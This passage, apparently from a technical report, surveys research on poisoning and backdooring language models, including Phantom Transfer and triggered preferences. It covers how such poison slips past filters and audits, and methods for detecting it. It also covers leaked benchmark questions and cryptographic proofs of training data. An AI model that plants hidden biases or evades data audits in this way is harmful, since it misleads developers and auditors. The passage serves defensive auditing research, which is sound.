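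Subliminal learning is awkward for an attacker to use because, in these experiments, it worked only when teacher and student came from the same or closely matched base models. A supplier would have to generate the data with a model whose base matched, or nearly matched, that of the model the buyer meant to train.

Phantom Transfer largely removes that limitation. Draganov and colleagues instructed a teacher model to favour a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) while giving short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer in which keyword searches or a model judge detected the target. The remaining answers looked like data for training a concise model. Student models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still learned to favour the target from them.

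The researchers then tried to stop the attack with eleven defences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, after training on the defended data, named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
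| Word frequencies, compared with ordinary text | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model judge that didn't know about the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model judge that knew the target and method | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four searches for unusual embeddings (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
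| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The first row is a baseline, so the attack faced ten defences. The four embedding searches were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. The test may have been unfairly hard for them, because every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. Paraphrasing and the classifier weakened the attack most. The classifier stopped the Stalin version, but it had a large advantage because the researchers trained it on poison for the same four targets.

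The word-frequency checks and model judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. On clean data, the versions without inside knowledge flagged 3.6% and 7.8%, so a flag was almost no evidence that an example was poisoned.

Phantom Transfer also differs from ordinary backdoors in that its strength depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, and both mixtures were 40% poisoned. An outsider who plants a few hundred web pages therefore couldn't expect much from this method, but a supplier that writes a developer's entire fine-tuning set could, because it controls all of the data.

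In the example, one firm sold the developer all 50,000 fine-tuning examples. If a model wrote them, the firm could have given it a hidden instruction and removed the obvious traces. Every example would then be poisoned, but the data could still pass every inspection of the text, even if an auditor read all 50,000 examples.

### What audits of the finished model caught

Since the text looks innocent, an auditor might do better to question the trained model. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models biased towards Reagan. They asked direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned models in every evaluation, and an unpoisoned model in 30% of evaluations.

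Detecting a problem was easier than identifying its cause. In 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the model, GPT-5 identified the problem as an attempt to steer the model's opinions. It mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of evaluations, and never for two of the four models. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, barely separated the poisoned models from the clean one. With its standard settings, it scored the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean one 6.4.

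Conditional backdoors were even harder to find, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to come across it by luck. The researchers made models that favoured Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan. Direct questions raised an alarm in 80% of evaluations for one model but in 20% or fewer for the other three, compared with 10% for the clean model. None of those alarms identified a backdoor.

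### Testing the dataset with a model

Some newer methods use how a model responds to a whole dataset instead of examining each item separately. They need the complete data and often access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor couldn't run them with only a published summary or certificate.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how a dataset will change a model before anyone trains on it. They average the model's internal activity over the examples, add that average to its activity while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For a dataset with a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted that the model would name pandas 25.8% of the time. After training, the model named them 30% of the time, up from 13.4% before.

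Other predictions were much worse. For a Reagan dataset, the method predicted 22%, but the true figure was 98.4%. It predicted a stronger preference for New York City, but the preference almost disappeared. Still, keyword searches and a model judge had detected nothing in any of these datasets. Wang and colleagues tested only datasets in which every example carried the bias, and their test questions were about the right subject, which an auditor wouldn't know.

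A second method names the trait itself. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the idea that if a hidden instruction shaped a dataset, a model given that instruction should predict the dataset unusually well. Their method, SALVE, has three steps:

1. Put a string of adjustable numbers where a model's instructions would normally go, and tune them until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
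2. Ask the model to put those numbers into words.
3. Build up a written instruction sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best help the model predict the data.

The researchers tested SALVE on number sequences written by models with a secret favourite animal. Of the 20 instructions it recovered, 18 named the right animal. It also usually recovered the trait from real preference data that the researchers had selected to make models flattering or malicious. Random selections from the same data almost always produced bland instructions. SALVE did much better than anyone could by reading the text. But the researchers tested only datasets built to have hidden effects, and SALVE may reveal only the strongest effect in a dataset, so a bland result doesn't prove that the data is clean.

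An auditor with access to both the data and the model can combine methods. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent to do this. The agent can read individual fine-tuning examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and question the model from before and after fine-tuning. It then assigns a risk level. Comparing the two versions helps because a strange answer that appears only after fine-tuning suggests that the fine-tuning data caused it. The comparison would not expose a backdoor already in the base model.

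### What provenance adds

Draganov et al. and Cloud et al. both argue that safety checks should include where data came from, because the text alone can't show whether the data is safe. Provenance can help an auditor work out, for example, how many people had a chance to plant something in a document, but it can't show that the document is clean.

The text of a published novel might come from an author and a few editors, while anyone may have written the text on a web page. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined. At that rate, about 8.7 million pages of the web crawl in the example would have one. A record that a page came from a respected newspaper's website would be accurate but would not show that strangers wrote part of the page. The crawler could record which text came from comments, or leave the comments out. A list of pages whose domains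 had changed owners would show the auditor where someone might have replaced the original text.

The auditor can also use these records to decide where to look first. Suppose the records show that only known contributors could have written 255 million of the corpus's documents, but strangers could have edited the other 5 million. The auditor has time to read 60,000. A random sample of that size from the full corpus would have a 6% chance of including at least one of 250 planted documents. If all 250 are among the 5 million that strangers could have edited, sampling only from those would raise the chance to 95%. Dividing the corpus this way doesn't make poison any easier to recognise, and it would mislead the auditor if the attacker were a known contributor, like the freelancer.

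For synthetic data, the most useful records describe how a model produced it. A certifier would want the exact version of the model with a hash of its parameters, the full instructions it received, its settings, and details of any filtering afterwards. In Phantom Transfer, nobody could see the attack in the teacher model's answers, but anyone who read its instructions would have understood the attack at once, because they told the model to favour the target.

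A supplier could leave the hidden instruction out of the record, but an auditor may be able to test for the omission. Hu, Koyejo and Potts show that, in theory, no other instructions predict a dataset as well as the ones that produced it. On the number sequences, they measured an average prediction error of 0.516 with a model's default instructions, 0.437 with the ones SALVE recovered, and 0.410 with the true ones. If a supplier claimed to have used the default instructions and the auditor found others that reduced the error by a similar amount, the supplier would need to explain the difference. The test requires running the model that wrote the data, and heavy filtering could make the comparison less clear.

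Records that link datasets to one another make a further test possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) describes STIFLE, a method for finding an unknown trait in a teacher model that generated several datasets. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and look for a change that is nearly the same in every copy. Learning to write code changes a model differently from learning to solve puzzles, but a trait of the teacher should change it in much the same way each time. The researchers then exaggerate the shared change and observe how the model behaves.

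STIFLE recovered hidden animal preferences across seven kinds of task, without prior information about the trait. It always returns some shared change, even when there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues treat the result as a reason to look closer. It also depends on knowing that one model wrote all the datasets. A supplier's customers could each hold only one dataset, which would leave them unable to run the test, but a certifier with records of all the sales could run it.

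### If the certified supplier is the attacker

Most of these benefits assume that the supplier is honest and that someone else planted the poison. If the firm that sold the 50,000 fine-tuning examples is the attacker, its certificate can still be completely accurate, because the firm did produce the data, it owns the rights, and the hash matches. The certificate even helps the attack a little, because it gives the developer a reason to spend its time checking the web crawl instead.

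A certifier can reduce the risk by taking over the step where a dishonest supplier could hide something. For synthetic data, it could run the recorded model on the recorded instructions itself and certify its own output. Generating 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 50 million tokens, which is a small job. This rules out undeclared instructions, but not a bias that the supplier trained into the model beforehand, as Cloud and colleagues did with their insecure-code teacher. To address that, the certifier would have to use a model from an independent source or investigate how the supplier trained its own. The certifier can't use this method for examples written by people, because there is no model to rerun.

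The developer could also split the purchase among several firms. With four suppliers of 12,500 examples each, a hostile one would control 25% of the fine-tuning data instead of all of it, which should weaken an attack like Phantom Transfer. Splitting the purchase would do little against an ordinary backdoor, since one supplier could still include 250 poisoned examples, and Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly helped. It would also give three more firms the chance to plant a backdoor. Whether to split the purchase therefore depends on which attack the developer considers more likely.

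Whatever the developer chooses, examining the data cannot reveal every risk. The records may help investigators trace the source after an attack, but by then the model is in use. In the agentic backdoor study, Hu and colleagues recommend also controlling what an agent can do, for example by running it in a restricted environment and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Those controls can work even if the trigger is unknown, because the agent must issue the attacker's command before it can do any damage.

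## Checking whether test questions leaked into the training data

Leaked test questions can make an auditor wrong about how a model behaves, even though they don't make the model behave badly. Suppose an auditor gives the example model a 500-question test of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. The model gets 50% of unseen questions right, but 60 of the 500 were in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. It therefore answers 57 + 220 = 277 questions correctly, and the auditor reports a score of 55.4%, which is 5.4 points higher than its score on unseen questions. Chance alone would typically move the score by about 2.2 points.

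If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 55%, the leak triggers them unnecessarily, which is expensive but fairly safe. A leak can also hide a dangerous ability. If the 60 leaked questions were in the fine-tuning data with refusals attached, the model might refuse all 60 and answer half of the others correctly, scoring 44%. Leaks in a test of honesty, like those in the refusal test described earlier, usually make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI uses test results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments a developer gives for believing a model is safe.

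### Matching text and canary strings

A certifier who holds the data can start with n-gram matching, which looks for runs of *n* consecutive words that appear in both the test and the training data. A 100-word question contains 91 runs of ten words, so a test with 500 questions of that length has about 45,500. Software reads through the corpus once and flags every document that contains one of these runs. This finds a question copied into the middle of a long web page, which comparing hashes of whole documents would miss.

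Matching runs of words also flags text that hasn't leaked. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give the example of two different algebra questions that match because both offer the answers "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Missed leaks are a bigger problem. They had a language model reword questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or translate them into Chinese. They then scored detection methods from 0 to 1, with credit for finding leaks and a penalty for false alarms. Matching ten-word runs scored at least 0.82 on exact copies, but 0 on reworded and translated questions in all three subjects they tried.

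Models still learn the answers from reworded questions. These are the scores of models with 13 billion parameters before and after training on them:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school maths) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Yang and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of entire tests, with 16 passes for MMLU, so an accidental leak would usually have a smaller effect.

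Some test makers add a canary string, a long random code that marks files for developers to remove from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, introduced one in 2022. Searching for the code is easy, but someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave the code out. Not all developers filter on the code, either. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench code, and Google filters out text containing test questions rather than text containing the code. A model that can reproduce the code hasn't necessarily seen the questions, because blog posts and other tests also contain the code. A certifier should search for both the code and the questions.

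### Searching for paraphrases

Yang and colleagues proposed catching reworded questions by using embeddings to find the training items most similar to each test question, then asking a language model whether any of them is the same question. This method scored at least 0.94 on the reworded and translated MMLU questions. Embeddings alone were less reliable, and one embedding model scored below 0.2 on the Chinese translations.

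The search is affordable. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, the example corpus would take about eight days. If the certifier then checks the 100 closest matches for each of the 500 questions, the language model must judge 50,000 pairs, or perhaps 75 million tokens. That would cost less than $10 at the price assumed earlier, and less than $400 with a judge fifty times as expensive.

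Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's published training data for duplicates of test questions. They searched all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data, and counted an item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve a test question. By that definition, the data contained duplicates of 76% of the questions in a test of competition programming and all of those in MBPP, a test of basic programming. The Olmo team had already filtered the data. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried other developers' filters on the duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%.

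Their definition is broad. For example, one MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such a function. But the researchers also found about half of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, verbatim in Olmo 3's data for reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

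Even loose duplicates of test questions can raise scores on questions that never leaked. Spiesberger and colleagues took half of MuSR, a reasoning test with 250 questions, rewrote each question four times, and mixed the 500 rewritten versions into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes, three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than models trained on clean data. For one of the three, part of the gap came from the clean model getting worse. An auditor who dropped the 60 leaked questions from the example test and rescored the other 440 might therefore still get an inflated score.

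Before accepting a low contamination figure, an auditor should ask how the developer searched for leaked questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that at most 0.057% of the documents in its synthetic datasets overlapped with tests, and calls this negligible. But the check only matched ten-word runs, and the documents were web pages that language models had rephrased. The models had probably reworded any leaked questions too, which the check could miss.

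### Comparing secret data with a secret test

All of these searches need the test and the training data in the same place. A developer may not want to reveal its data, and an auditor who hands over a secret test risks seeing it turn up in the next training set. A certifier can solve this by holding both in escrow:

1. The developer and the test's owner each send an encrypted copy to the certifier, which opens them on a computer with no network connection.
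2. The certifier checks the training data against its signed Merkle root, so the developer can't leave out awkward documents.
3. The certifier searches for exact copies, canary strings and paraphrases.
4. It tells the auditor how many questions leaked and tells the test's owner which ones to retire.
5. It deletes both copies.

The two owners never see each other's text. The certifier sees everything, however, so a thief who broke into its systems could take both.

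Exchanging hashes is no safer. If the test's owner sends the developer a hash of every ten-word run in the test, someone with the list who guesses the first ten words of a question can work out the rest. The next run repeats nine of those words, so the attacker can try perhaps 50,000 possible words in the tenth place, see which one produces a hash on the list, and repeat this for each later word.

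Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest of either. In one common version, each party has a secret key for scrambling items, and scrambling an item with both keys gives the same result in either order.

1. The test's owner scrambles its 45,500 runs and sends them to the developer, which scrambles them again and returns them.
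2. The developer scrambles every ten-word run in its corpus and sends those to the test's owner, who scrambles them again.
3. The test's owner compares the two doubly scrambled lists. Any run that was in both the test and the corpus now appears on both lists.

The owner learns which questions matched if the developer keeps the test's runs in order, but only how many runs matched if the developer shuffles them first. The example corpus has about 200 billion runs. Scrambling them once would take one processor core about 2,800 hours at an assumed 20,000 a second, and the results would fill 6.4 terabytes, which is a big job but feasible. Either side could still cheat by lying about its list, so a certifier may need to check the inputs.

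| Method | What the developer can learn about the test | What the test's owner can learn about the data | What the certifier sees | Finds paraphrases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending hashes of the test | Possibly whole questions | Only what the developer reports | Nothing | No |
| Private set intersection | Its approximate length | Its approximate size, and which runs match or how many | Nothing, unless it checks the inputs | No |
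| Escrow | Nothing | Which questions leaked | Everything | Yes |

Escrow is usually the better choice if the owners of the test and the training data both trust the certifier, because the cryptographic method misses every reworded question. Sharing one certifier also saves everyone work, as it does with supplier inspections.

The test can still leak when the auditor uses it, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers could record the questions. *TRUCE* (2024) describes ways to evaluate models while keeping the test private. It acknowledges that an audit of a private test may miss problems with the test.

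### Testing a model without its data

An auditor who has neither the training data nor a cryptographic record of the training run has to rely on how the model behaves. Membership inference uses that behaviour to estimate whether particular text was in the training data. Models usually assign higher probability to text they were trained on, but some text is predictable anyway, so newer methods combine evidence from many test questions.

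*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Only 201 of 335 verdicts, or 60%, were correct. That is a poor result, because a method can often get half its verdicts right by always giving the same answer. In one group of 16 verdicts, one method returned "no" every time and another returned "yes" every time.

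The most successful method compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model can't have seen. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right when the two sets were closely matched. But on OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, it wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the practice questions for two tests, at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the practice questions differed from the test questions in style or difficulty. They conclude that such methods can't yet replace transparency about where training data came from.

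Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that even a better method couldn't provide proof. An investigator needs to know how often the method wrongly identifies text as training data, which depends on how the model would have behaved without that text. Nobody outside the company can retrain a large model to find out. Comparing the text with something similar doesn't solve the problem. A model that had never trained on the Harry Potter novels would still predict them more accurately than versions with a hero called Leo Osborne, because many websites discuss Harry Potter. Similarly, if a safety test is widely discussed, an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model had trained on the test itself.

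A test's owner can prepare to prove a leak by hiding one of 1,000 random codes in the test's files. If a model later assigns that code a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of that happening without exposure is at most one in 1,000. This works only if the code doesn't spread to other text, so the widely copied BIG-bench code wouldn't qualify.

Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim copies as proof that test questions were in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports examples of such copying from a test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the task's wording for some tasks, and Google's did so for one task when given only its identification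 number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. A model that reproduces nothing may still have been trained on the questions, so this method can't certify that a test hasn't leaked.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order of the questions instead. If a test's makers put the questions in random order, a model that has never seen the test is no more likely to assign the highest probability to that order than to any other. The auditor compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with those it assigns to random shuffles. If the published order scores higher than all of 99 shuffles, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 100. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the method reliably detected tests of about 1,000 questions that appeared in the training data at least ten times,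 and it sometimes detected tests that appeared only twice. But it would miss 60 questions scattered across different web pages. It also needs the model's probabilities, which a developer may not provide.

An auditor can also write a parallel test, with new questions that are as hard as the old ones, and see whether the model does worse on it. With 500 questions in each test, scores of 55.4% and 50% differ by only 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain the gap. The auditor would need about 1,300 questions in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

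In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of a competition maths test to the training data of small models. With about 100 copies, the models scored near the maximum, but their scores fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. These models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve such problems without memorising them, so a more capable model would show a smaller drop. The MuSR experiment suggests that training on leaked questions can also raise scores on new questions of the same kind, so scores on a parallel test may be inflated too. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also using a different test from the same field.

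A private test can also help show whether questions leaked. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised scores by 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources and by 5.7 points on a private test. The similar gains suggest that this stage of training didn't benefit much from leaked questions. They don't rule out an earlier leak, which could have raised the public scores before and after reinforcement learning.

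### Why a clean result expires

A contamination certificate covers only specific tests, so one signed in March does not cover a test published in June. The answers to the June test may already be in the data, because many tests reuse older material. For example, SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, but programmers had already published the fixes for its bugs.

A new version of the dataset needs a new check even if the tests stay the same. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that people quickly copy new tests into repositories, forums and other datasets. A new web crawl can therefore collect questions that weren't online when the certifier checked the previous version.

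Test questions can also leak less obviously, through synthetic data. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 questions in a dataset written by an OpenAI model. The questions may not even have to appear in the text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model on GPQA, a test of advanced science, and had it answer everyday requests. A student model trained on those answers improved from 26.3% to 31.3% on GPQA, but the test has only 198 questions, so that is ten more correct answers. When the teacher hadn't trained on GPQA, the student's score didn't change. Students also improved after training only on teachers' number sequences, but only one of these cases included a comparison with a teacher that hadn't trained on the test, and the difference was just three answers. A certifier can't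 find this kind of leak by comparing texts, so it should ask which model wrote the data and which tests that model was trained on.

Even after a certifier has cleared a model's pretraining data, test questions can leak in during post-training, as the ZebraLogic puzzles did. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods perform close to random guessing when detecting leaks from reinforcement learning. It offers a better method, but checking the data from every training stage is safer. Checking training data still doesn't catch answers that a model finds during the test. Anthropic corrected some of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, for this reason.

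Findings of contamination can go out of date too. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), even 12 copies of a question can stop having a significant effect on the score if the model then trains on enough new text. A count of leaked questions therefore doesn't show how much they raised the score, so the auditor still needs a parallel test to estimate that.

To make its limits clear, a certificate should give the dataset's Merkle root, a hash of each test, the training stages covered, the search methods and the date. If the developer lets the certifier keep the corpus's embeddings, the certifier can renew the certificate for a new test by searching for the new questions without processing the whole corpus again. For the example corpus, the embeddings would take up about two terabytes at 8 kilobytes per document. The certifier would need the developer's help only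 to read the closest matches.

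## Showing that a model was trained on the certified data and nothing else

Suppose certifiers have examined the whole example corpus and all 50,000 fine-tuning examples, and found no poison or leaked test questions. A week before release, the developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 more examples that nobody has examined. The certificates are still accurate, because the files they describe haven't changed, but they no longer cover everything the model was trained on.

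To close this gap, an auditor needs proof of training data, which is evidence that lets an outsider check which data a developer used to train a model.

### What the proof has to establish

The proof must show that the developer used all the data it declared. A developer might declare 5,000 examples of refusing harmful requests and then leave them out of training because they made the model less helpful. The proof must also show that the developer used no other data, which is usually harder because finding traces of one document in a model doesn't rule out the influence of others.

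An auditor doesn't have to search for secret training runs. Training is a calculation, and the same starting parameters, program, data and random seeds produce the same final parameters, apart from small rounding differences. If the auditor can follow an unbroken chain of updates from a known starting point to the released model, any other training the developer did can have affected the model only through one of those inputs. The developer could still use undeclared data by starting from a model that had already learned from it, hiding it inside the training program, or training another model on it and declaring only the text that model generates. Good proofs can address the starting point and the program. The generated text is declared data, so the auditor has to investigate its origin separately.

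The chain must end at the model people actually use. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider can serve a smaller or more compressed model than the one it advertises. Cryptographic proofs can tie an answer to a particular model, but the speed of proving varies widely. One system takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly, while a company reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model.

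### Statistical tests on checkpoints

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check training data by testing a model's checkpoints. Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses* that the method works because a language model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen, predicting a passage unusually well right after training on it. If the developer claims to have used certain articles just before saving a checkpoint, the auditor can test whether that checkpoint predicts them better than it would if it had not just trained on them.

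This method works fairly well for spotting declared data that the developer left out. It is weak at detecting added data, which an auditor worried about poisoning or leaked questions most needs to find. The declared articles leave their traces whether or not the developer mixed in something else, and when Liu and Sharma tested the method, it couldn't reliably detect additions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of every update

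A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In principle, a developer can use one to show that it trained a model correctly on a certified dataset while keeping both the data and the model secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that does this for fine-tuning:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a Merkle root of the dataset, a hash of the starting model, and a hash of the training settings.
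2. For each update, it proves that every example in the batch belongs to that dataset. It can let a public random seed choose the examples, so that the auditor can work out which ones it used, or keep the choice secret.
3. It proves that the new parameters follow from the old ones and the batch under the declared settings.
4. It combines the proofs for all the updates into one.
5. The auditor checks the combined proof against the published hashes, which takes about a fifth of a second.

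Each update starts from the parameters the last one produced, so the developer can't add an undeclared batch. The system covers only adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer can train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. A backdoor already in the base model would remain, and the proof would still be valid.

Producing the proofs takes much longer than checking them. The paper reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update but doesn't give the size of its base model. At 64 examples per update, fine-tuning the example model takes 782 updates, so the proofs would take 3.6 to 6.8 hours. VeriLoRA, a similar system that Xia and colleagues review, takes 122 to 249 seconds per update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At the higher figure, proofs for 782 updates would take 54 hours, or longer if VeriLoRA's measured updates used smaller batches.

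VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the updates they verify. One reason is that AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on special kinds of whole numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate result, which comes to about 2.9 terabytes of data for one update to a model with 7 billion parameters. The software can handle this on one graphics processor only because it works through the model one layer at a time.

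Pretraining is even harder to prove because it changes every parameter. Kaizen, a system that proves full updates, took almost 15 minutes per update on an image model with only 10 million parameters. Even at VeriLoRA's ratio of a thousand hours of proving per hour of training, proving a month-long pretraining run would take 83 years on the same hardware.

### Proofs that leave out the training

Some systems are much faster because they don't prove any updates. Their names and descriptions refer to training, so an auditor could easily overlook that they address different questions.

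*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) lets a developer prove how a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses, without revealing the model's parameters. The developer first commits to the model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its parameters. The auditor reveals the test only after that, so the developer can't adapt the model to it. For example, the auditor could send 200 new harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and learn the probability the model assigns to each refusal.

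For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving a score on 512 tokens takes an estimated 131 seconds, or about seven hours for 200 such requests. Computing the fingerprint takes roughly another half hour, but only once per model. The researchers got these times by adding up measurements of separate operations, so a complete proof might take longer. The method defends well against a developer that trains on a test after seeing it. However, the proof contains nothing about the training data, and a test that was already online could have leaked into that data before the developer committed to the model.

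*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) sets out to prove which dataset a model learned from. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, including a hash. A provider fine-tunes a model on the data and calculates how much each parameter changed. It then combines those changes with random-looking numbers derived partly from the signature, and proves that it did the arithmetic correctly. The researchers tried this with a model of 8 billion parameters and 800 training examples. Their tables give proving times of 1.45 seconds and about two minutes.

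The published protocol doesn't support the researchers' claim that the proof gives statistical guarantees that the model learned from the stated data. A provider could fine-tune on completely different data, combine the resulting changes with numbers derived from the hospital's signature, and pass every check, because no step compares the parameters with the contents of the dataset. The formal security definition counts a proof as forged only if the authority never signed the description. So the proof shows that the provider holds a signed description and a changed model, but not that the model was trained on the data described.

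### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area designed to prevent tampering, even by the computer's owner. The processor can then sign an attestation of what it ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), describes the basic guarantee that a specific program produced a specific output from a specific input. An auditor could apply this guarantee to training.

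1. The auditor inspects the training program and records its hash.
2. The processor loads the program into the isolated area and computes the hash itself.
3. The program checks the dataset against the certified Merkle root and then trains the model.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes of the program, the dataset, the starting model and the finished model.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the last hash with that of the released model.

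Keeping the whole training run inside the isolated area meets both requirements of proof of training data and takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, secure hardware added 3% to 6% to the training time, but the isolated area held only the software that selected the data and enforced the settings. The main calculations ran outside it, so the figure doesn't show how much time protecting a complete training run would add.

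The auditor must trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Namazi and colleagues note that secure hardware remains vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by measuring things like timing or power use. An attacker who extracts the signing key can sign false attestations. Even if the hardware is secure, proof that a program fetched a file from the newspaper company's server doesn't make the file's contents correct, as Allen and colleagues say of such systems in general.

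### Recording every update and replaying a few

A developer could instead record its training run and repeat a random sample of the updates to show that the record is accurate. Simple versions of this require a lot of storage. Suppose the developer of the example model trains on 4 million tokens per update, so that pretraining takes 65,000 updates. A copy of the model's state includes the parameters and the running averages that the training software keeps. At 12 bytes per parameter, each copy takes up 156 gigabytes, so saving one after every update would take about 10 petabytes.

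Liu and Sharma avoid this by recording small fingerprints. Their system produces a certificate that starts with hashes of the starting model and the training program. It then adds a record for each update:

1. Before the update, the system fingerprints the parameters, the running averages and the batch of data.
2. The developer's program performs the update, and the system fingerprints the new parameters and running averages.
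3. The system computes a random-looking number from the record so far. With a 1% replay rate, this selects about one update in a hundred.
4. For a selected update, the system restores the earlier state, runs the declared program on the declared batch again, and compares the results.
5. The system signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and moves on to a new signing key.

The developer has to commit to each update's result before learning whether the system will replay it, so it can't cheat only on the updates that won't be replayed. Because each record contains a hash of the previous one, the developer can't delete or insert an update later without breaking the chain of hashes. Each update must also start from the state in which the previous one ended.

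The fingerprint of the parameters is called a *sketch*. For a row of 1,000 parameters, for example, the system calculates ten weighted sums, using fixed random weights, and records them. Changing one parameter changes the sums. To keep all ten sums exactly the same, a cheat would have to change at least eleven parameters in a carefully balanced way. The sums are quick to calculate, and anyone with the finished model can recalculate them to check that the certificate belongs to it.

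The system takes a secure hash of the whole batch, which fixes exactly what the developer declared. It also hashes every run of tokens of a certain length, moving along the text one token at a time, so that an auditor can look up a particular passage wherever it falls in a batch.

The system also measures the size of the training program. Otherwise, a developer could store undeclared text in the program and declare harmless batches that the program ignores.

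Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Copying the model's state and writing the records took most of the extra time, so replaying 2% of updates instead of 1% might not take much longer.

The researchers also swapped, added and removed training data while replaying 1% of updates. They report detecting these changes with near certainty at every amount that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. In a separate test, they tried to change how a 100-million-parameter model behaved on certain texts without changing its sketch, and the sketch exposed every attempt they report.

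### How many altered updates a replay catches

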